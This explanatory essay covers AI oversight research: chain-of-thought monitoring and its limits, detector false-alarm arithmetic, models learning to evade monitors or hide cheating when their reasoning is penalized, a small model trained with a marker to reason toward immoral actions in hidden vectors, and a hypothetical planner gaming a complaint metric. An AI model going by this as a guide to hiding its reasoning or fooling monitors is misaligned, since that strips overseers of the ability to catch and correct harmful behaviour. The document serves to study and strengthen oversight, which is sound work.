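*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* points the other way. It suppressed one step of a model's reasoning at a time and measured how much this changed the probabilities of the words in the next step. The average change was 0.75 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.32 after training on preferences and 1.42 in the fully trained model. Later training made each step depend more on the one before it, but a closely connected chain of reasoning could still have little effect on the answer.

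Liu, Wang and colleagues followed agents through training that taught them to reason before acting. The agents' immediate actions and their actions after reasoning improved together, so reasoning kept about the same advantage. The researchers then replaced an agent's reasoning with text that supported a different action. Later checkpoints were more likely to still take the action they would have taken without reasoning.

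This could mean that the agents had become more rigid or that their judgement had improved. The researchers chose the replacement text at random, and an agent with better judgement should reject bad reasoning more often. Inserting correct reasoning when the agent's immediate action is wrong would help separate these explanations, because we would expect only a rigid agent to resist the correction.

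A comparison also needs several training runs, because the same method can have different effects. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small models on games in which the right switch was uncommon. The models learned none of the nine switches in 138 of 210 runs, all nine in 53, and some in only 19. A developer who had made only one run could have concluded either that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to switch when they should or that it makes them more likely to.

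Overall accuracy is a poor measure of drift because it can improve while takeovers become more common. Suppose researchers give two checkpoints the same 1,000 cases with a changed goal. The invented figures below assume that if an agent gets a case right in ordinary use, it can also solve that case by reasoning at length.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cases it solves by reasoning at length | 600 | 800 |
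| Of these, cases where it takes the old action in ordinary use | 30 | 80 |
| Cases it gets right in ordinary use | 570 | 720 |
| Share of solvable cases with a possible takeover | 5% | 10% |

The late checkpoint is more accurate, yet it is twice as likely to take the old action in a case it could have solved.

### When most alarms are false

Running every test on every decision would cost far more than the cached policy saves, so a developer would probably want a cheap detector, such as a probe, that flags suspicious decisions. Even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if takeovers are rare. Let b be the share of decisions that are takeovers, s the share of takeovers that the detector catches and f the share of other decisions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

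s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose the detector catches 95% of takeovers and wrongly flags 5% of other decisions, and 2% of decisions are takeovers. Of 10,000 decisions, 200 are takeovers, and the detector catches 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800 decisions, so only 190 of its 680 alarms, or about 28%, are correct. To make 90% of alarms correct while still catching 95% of takeovers, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%.

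The detector is still useful for choosing which decisions to check. Having the agent reason at length about the 680 flagged decisions takes much less computation than doing so for all 10,000, and those 680 include nearly all of the takeovers. The developer can also focus on situations where takeovers are more likely, such as familiar tasks with one changed constraint. If 20% of the decisions in those situations are takeovers, about 83% of the alarms will be correct.

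Adding a second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 88% of the decisions that both flagged would be takeovers. But two detectors that rely on the model's written reasoning would probably be wrong about many of the same decisions.

An increase in false alarms can also look like drift. If further training raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7% without changing the number of takeovers, alarms would increase from 680 to 876 per 10,000 decisions. A developer who assumed the rate was still 5% would conclude that takeovers had risen from 2% to about 4% of decisions. Researchers therefore have to remeasure the detector's errors at each checkpoint, using cases where they already know whether a takeover occurred. They could create such cases by training a known habit into a copy of the model, though a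 detector that finds a planted habit may miss one that arose by accident.

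## Can people keep oversight of behaviour that is no longer reasoned out?

To test for takeovers, a researcher has to run a model again under altered conditions. A company running millions of agents can't do that for every action, so it uses a second model, the monitor, to read what each agent writes and does and flag anything suspicious. The chain of thought is often the most informative part. An agent that deliberately fails a test gives the same wrong answers as one that doesn't know the material, and its reasoning may be the only thing that shows the difference. But monitoring the chain of thought works only if the reasoning that matters is written there.

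### Why hard tasks should leave a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues for overseeing models by reading their written reasoning, which its subtitle calls a "new and fragile opportunity". When a calculation is too long for one pass through the network, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a monitor can read them.

Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), used this to explain why earlier studies of monitoring disagreed. In many of the failures, a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer to an easy question, but the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The model didn't need the text to answer, so the text could be a justification written afterwards. When the researchers used tasks that did require written reasoning, the monitor could follow that reasoning almost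 perfectly, although models learned to evade it after enough training against it. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, and Farquhar say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team's work helped move the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

This argument offers no protection against behaviour that needs no written steps. Suppose a share u of an agent's harmful actions needs no written reasoning, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought then misses

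u + (1 − u) × m

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning will miss about 3% of harmful actions if 1% of them leave no sign in the reasoning and it overlooks 2% of the rest. If further training raises the share that leave no sign to 10%, the monitor will miss about 12%, and even a perfect monitor would miss 10%. Internalization raises this share by design, and ordinary training may raise it unintentionally.

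### How much can models do without writing?

One way to measure how much a model can do without written reasoning is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics, with no chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure.

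*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) used 37 sets of tasks and found a similar range, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks were too easy. Astra got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, so its success rate hardly fell as tasks got longer, and the standard calculation on the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The analysts then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes, or about a minute and a half for 80% reliability. Among the 16 sets that could each support its own estimate, the median was only two or three minutes.

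A horizon of 30 minutes also doesn't mean that Astra can silently do as much planning as a person could in half an hour. A problem may take a person that long because they have to search for a theorem that the model recalls at once. Still, Astra solved tasks that seem to need several steps in sequence, including chains of up to ten lookups, which it completed without error.

It is not clear what caused the improvement. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, discusses reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model processes the same text several times before writing the next token, so it can do more computation without writing it down. But the commentary quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the depth of the company's current models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI attributes most of the change to greater general ability. The commentary questions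 this, because the change is larger than past trends would predict, but notes that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news, since a company can't give up general ability as easily as it can drop a design feature. Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra mostly makes better use of its layers, as one would expect if training had turned more written procedures into fast ones.

OpenAI also tested how well monitors could tell what Astra had done when nobody had asked it to hide anything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in two tests because changes to the situation shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only outputs and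 actions did better with Astra, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Monitors that saw everything still did worse with Astra overall. Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitoring when testers told it to.

In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the same release, OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

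### What a safety case requires

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, sets out one in two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't do the dangerous thing.
2. If it uses its chain of thought to do the dangerous thing, the monitor will notice.

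Oversight doesn't require the written reasoning to be an accurate account of everything the model computes. The model may pad its text or work out harmless things silently, as long as it can't reason its way to a catastrophe unobserved.

The first part requires measuring the most the model can do without written reasoning, which is hard to do accurately. If the model can reason in its visible reply, the test overstates this ability. The test can also understate it by leaving out meaningless tokens, which give a model extra room to compute. In the analysis that estimated Astra's time horizon, adding a list of 500 counting numbers to each prompt raised its score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. A model might also fail such a test on purpose.

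For the second part, Schulz recommends the approach of Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help to hide their reasoning and checked whether the monitor still caught them. If the monitor is needed during wide deployment, the model must be unable to hide its reasoning, whatever the prompt, because it may come across advice on hiding in ordinary use. A monitor needed only for tests before release can meet a lower standard, since developers control what the model reads during those tests.

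Astra's results weaken the first part most directly, because the case covers only actions that are too hard to do without written reasoning, and fewer actions now qualify. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* also objects to the second part on the grounds that an agent may need written reasoning for a harmful task but not for the part that would reveal the harm. Similarly, someone plotting a revolution can write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they leave out the plot.

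### Reasoning that was necessary but left something out

A medical experiment shows that this kind of omission can happen without any intent to deceive. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult classification tasks, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the facts that had influenced the answer.

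They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought for many of the comparisons. Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact in the prompt, and p₀ the rate without it. Then at least a share

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the fact. If a is the share of those answers whose reasoning treats the fact as relevant, the monitorability score is a / R, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. At least 20% of its correct answers then depended on sex. If only 1% of the chains use sex in their reasoning, the score is 0.05.

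Bürger and colleagues kept only cases in which the model needed to reason, meaning that it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when forced to answer immediately. Its written reasoning in these cases could not be a justification for an answer it already had. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct thyroid diagnoses, and a note about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never presented either as a factor in its reasoning.

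The researchers tested whether the model worked out most of the diagnosis in writing and then added the effect of the patient's sex at the end without writing it down. They took reasoning the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, added the sex to the prompt without changing the reasoning, and made the model answer at the point where its answer had settled. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine, so most of the influence must have passed through the written reasoning. Knowing the patient's sex changed what the model wrote, though the text didn't say so.

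This looks like a learned association steering deliberation, as familiar problems steered Qwen3-32B's long chains of thought, but Bürger and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Their evidence is also limited because the largest model had 31 billion parameters, using a patient's sex in a diagnosis is often legitimate, and a model could get a perfect score by calling every fact important. They expect monitoring to become reliable again when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps devoted to it. If they are right, a monitor is more likely to catch a long, deliberate scheme than a habit that slightly biases every decision.

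A reader of any single transcript would have found a plausible diagnosis and nothing to flag. The influence showed up only in a comparison of many runs with and without the fact. Overseers can use the same method on a deployed model, but it takes a lot of computing time. The experiments in this paper took about 5,000 hours on high-end processors.

### Training that changes what the text reveals

Developers can also damage monitoring by training on the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalizing a model for what it wrote in its reasoning could lead it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. A developer who counted only the cheating visible in the reasoning would then overestimate the improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend against strong pressure on the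 chain of thought. Developers can also apply such pressure by accident, and *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that Anthropic did.

Pressure to save tokens is more common than this kind of accident, and it might seem harmless if it removes only padding. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) compares a plain length penalty with ProFIL, a method that targets text written after a model could already give the correct answer.

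1. Cut finished chains of thought short at each step and force an answer. Label every step after the first correct answer as unnecessary.
2. Train a probe to recognize such steps from the activations of a frozen copy of the model, whose weights never change.
3. During reinforcement learning, have the frozen copy read each new attempt. If the probe's average score is too high, give the attempt no reward, even if its answer is correct.

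The copy is frozen because a model trained using a probe on its own activations might learn to produce activations that fool the probe. The table shows results on 131 programming problems, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Chains flagged for unnecessary text | Problems solved | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 35 (26.7%) | 28 (21.4%) | 12,382 characters |
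| With a length penalty | 49 (37.4%) | 30 (22.9%) | 11,349 characters |
| With ProFIL | 10 (7.6%) | 24 (18.3%) | 11,875 characters |

The length penalty shortened the text but increased the share of flagged chains, so it seems to have cut useful reasoning along with padding. This increase is less certain than ProFIL's reduction. The margins of error overlap, Parekh and Goyal trained each version only once, and a separate judge comparing pairs of answers found the length-penalty version about as padded as the original. Another judge rated 73% of ProFIL's chains as faithful, up from 49% for the standard version.

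ProFIL solved four fewer problems than the standard version in this final test, though its peak score during training was higher. On three other kinds of task, accuracy stayed the same or rose. One risk is that a model stops checking its work. Checking can help only when the first answer is wrong, but the self-distilled models that stopped expressing doubt did much worse at mathematics.

ProFIL helps oversight mainly by giving the monitor less irrelevant text to read. It doesn't ensure that the remaining steps produced the answer. It also has no direct effect on a model that settles early on a wrong answer and defends it, because the method counts a model as committed only once it can give the correct answer.

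### Monitoring models that reason in vectors

Some models reason in internal vectors and leave no text of their reasoning. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested whether probes could monitor one. He trained a small, GPT-2-sized model on 10,000 everyday moral situations. A marker in the prompt was meant to make the model reason toward an immoral action in its vectors but still choose a moral one. When a second marker was added, it usually chose the immoral action. With the first marker alone, the model looked much the same from outside as it did in ordinary cases, acting morally 91.7% of the time compared with 94.2%.

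Ramjee trained probes on cases with the second marker, where the first marker visibly changed the model's behaviour. He then applied them to cases without the second marker, where the first marker had almost no visible effect. A probe on the first vector distinguished the two conditions 89.4% of the time, but accuracy fell to 58.3%, not far above chance, by the sixth vector. He concludes that monitors should look at the early part of such reasoning, where the model seems to form a plan that it later suppresses.

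A simpler explanation for much of this is that the probe detected traces of the first marker instead of immoral reasoning. That marker was in the prompt in every case the probe had to flag, during both training and testing, and its traces would also fade over later vectors. A better control would include a marker that the model had learned to ignore. Real misconduct has no marker, and developers would rarely have thousands of labelled examples of it. Probes may still be useful for models that write text, especially when the text is short, and OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

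### Can a fast policy inherit a slow overseer's judgement?

Developers could try to train good judgement into a fast policy instead of monitoring it from outside. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a method for this called iterated distillation and amplification.

1. **Amplify.** A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of a model and combining the results.
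2. **Distil.** Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
3. **Repeat.** The person now works with copies of the new model, which can handle harder parts.

Suppose a person must decide whether an agent may send a patient's file to an outside company. The person might ask one copy of the model whether the file identifies the patient, another whether a legal agreement covers the transfer, and a third whether the company needs the whole file. After distillation, the model gives the verdict at once, and the person can use that verdict to help answer a larger question, such as whether a hospital's entire data policy is sound. If each round of distillation preserves the person's judgement, the final model should quickly reach the decision the person would have reached after very long reflection.

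*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification on small algorithmic problems and found that models could learn complex behaviour this way. It describes the method as closely related to expert iteration, except that it has no external reward. This difference matters for oversight because there is no score for whether a data policy is wise, as there is in Go, where the final score eventually exposes a bad habit.

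The main objection is that errors will build up. If each round adds an error to 1% of answers and nothing removes any, about 18% of answers are wrong after 20 rounds. The real share could be higher, since one wrong answer can make every larger answer that depends on it wrong too.

One reply is that amplification also corrects errors, because the person can examine a doubtful answer with more help than the model had when it learned that answer. If each round corrects half of the errors and adds new ones to 1% of answers, the error rate levels off at about 2%. The person can also ask several copies of the model and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Christiano has also argued that the model doesn't have to copy the person's values exactly. If it is disposed to seek correction,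 it will help people find its remaining faults, so small differences from the person's values should shrink over time.

These replies work for errors that somebody notices. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they will often make the same mistake, and a majority vote among them will confirm it. Yu and colleagues' filter for distilling reasoning has this weakness. Correction can be limited in a similar way, as it was in KataGo, where search relied on the same judgement it was supposed to improve. A person who uses copies of a model to check it has a similar problem.

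Distillation also discards the questions and partial answers that people could have inspected. Developers can recover some of this by keeping the slow process available and using it to re-answer a random sample of the questions the fast model has answered. This check would still miss errors that both make, so some checks should use sources that don't depend on the model, such as measurements or experts working without it.

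### Are cached policies safer than planners?

A cached policy may be safer than a planner, even though it doesn't deliberate. A planner looks for whatever action scores best under its objective, including actions nobody foresaw. If the objective is slightly wrong, the planner tends to find actions that exploit the error. Suppose two agents have to reduce the number of open customer complaints. One has learned from thousands of well-handled complaints and answers new ones the same way. The other plans, and discovers that the quickest solution is to close every complaint unread. More computation makes the planner better at finding such solutions, while the cached policy keeps doing roughly what it learned from its examples.

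A cached policy is also easier to test. If it handles 1,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. For routine work, this may be better assurance than a readable chain of thought, which can leave out factors that affected the decision.

But this assurance holds only for cases of the same kind. Small transformers that had internalized counting lost accuracy when large numbers became more common. Training results also didn't show whether the CoinRun agents had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level. An agent that stays close to its training data can repeat an old action in a situation where that action has become harmful.

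An agent's own actions can also take it into unfamiliar situations. If each step has a 1% chance of doing so, an agent has about a 40% chance of reaching one within 50 steps. A warning system that looks for unusual inputs would catch some of these cases, but it would probably miss the request for a working-capital ratio without inventory, which looks almost exactly like an ordinary request.

Planners don't always cope better than fast learned policies. They need a sound objective and an up-to-date model of the world, and thinking before answering made some Qwen3 models more willing to help with harmful requests. It is also hard to tell from outside whether an agent is planning. Leela's chess network and the Sokoban agents had learned to look ahead within their layers, so a network that answers in one pass may be a planner whose plans nobody can read. Such a network could have the main weaknesses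 of both kinds of agent, pursuing a wrong goal in new situations and leaving no record of its plans.

A cached policy is therefore easiest to justify in work that is repetitive, reversible and close to what the developer tested. Where conditions change or mistakes can't be undone, written deliberation is worthwhile, even though the text is an incomplete record of the agent's reasoning. Limits on what an agent can do help in both cases. If an agent can prepare a payment but needs a person's approval to send it, that person can check the amount and the recipient without knowing whether the agent reasoned about them.
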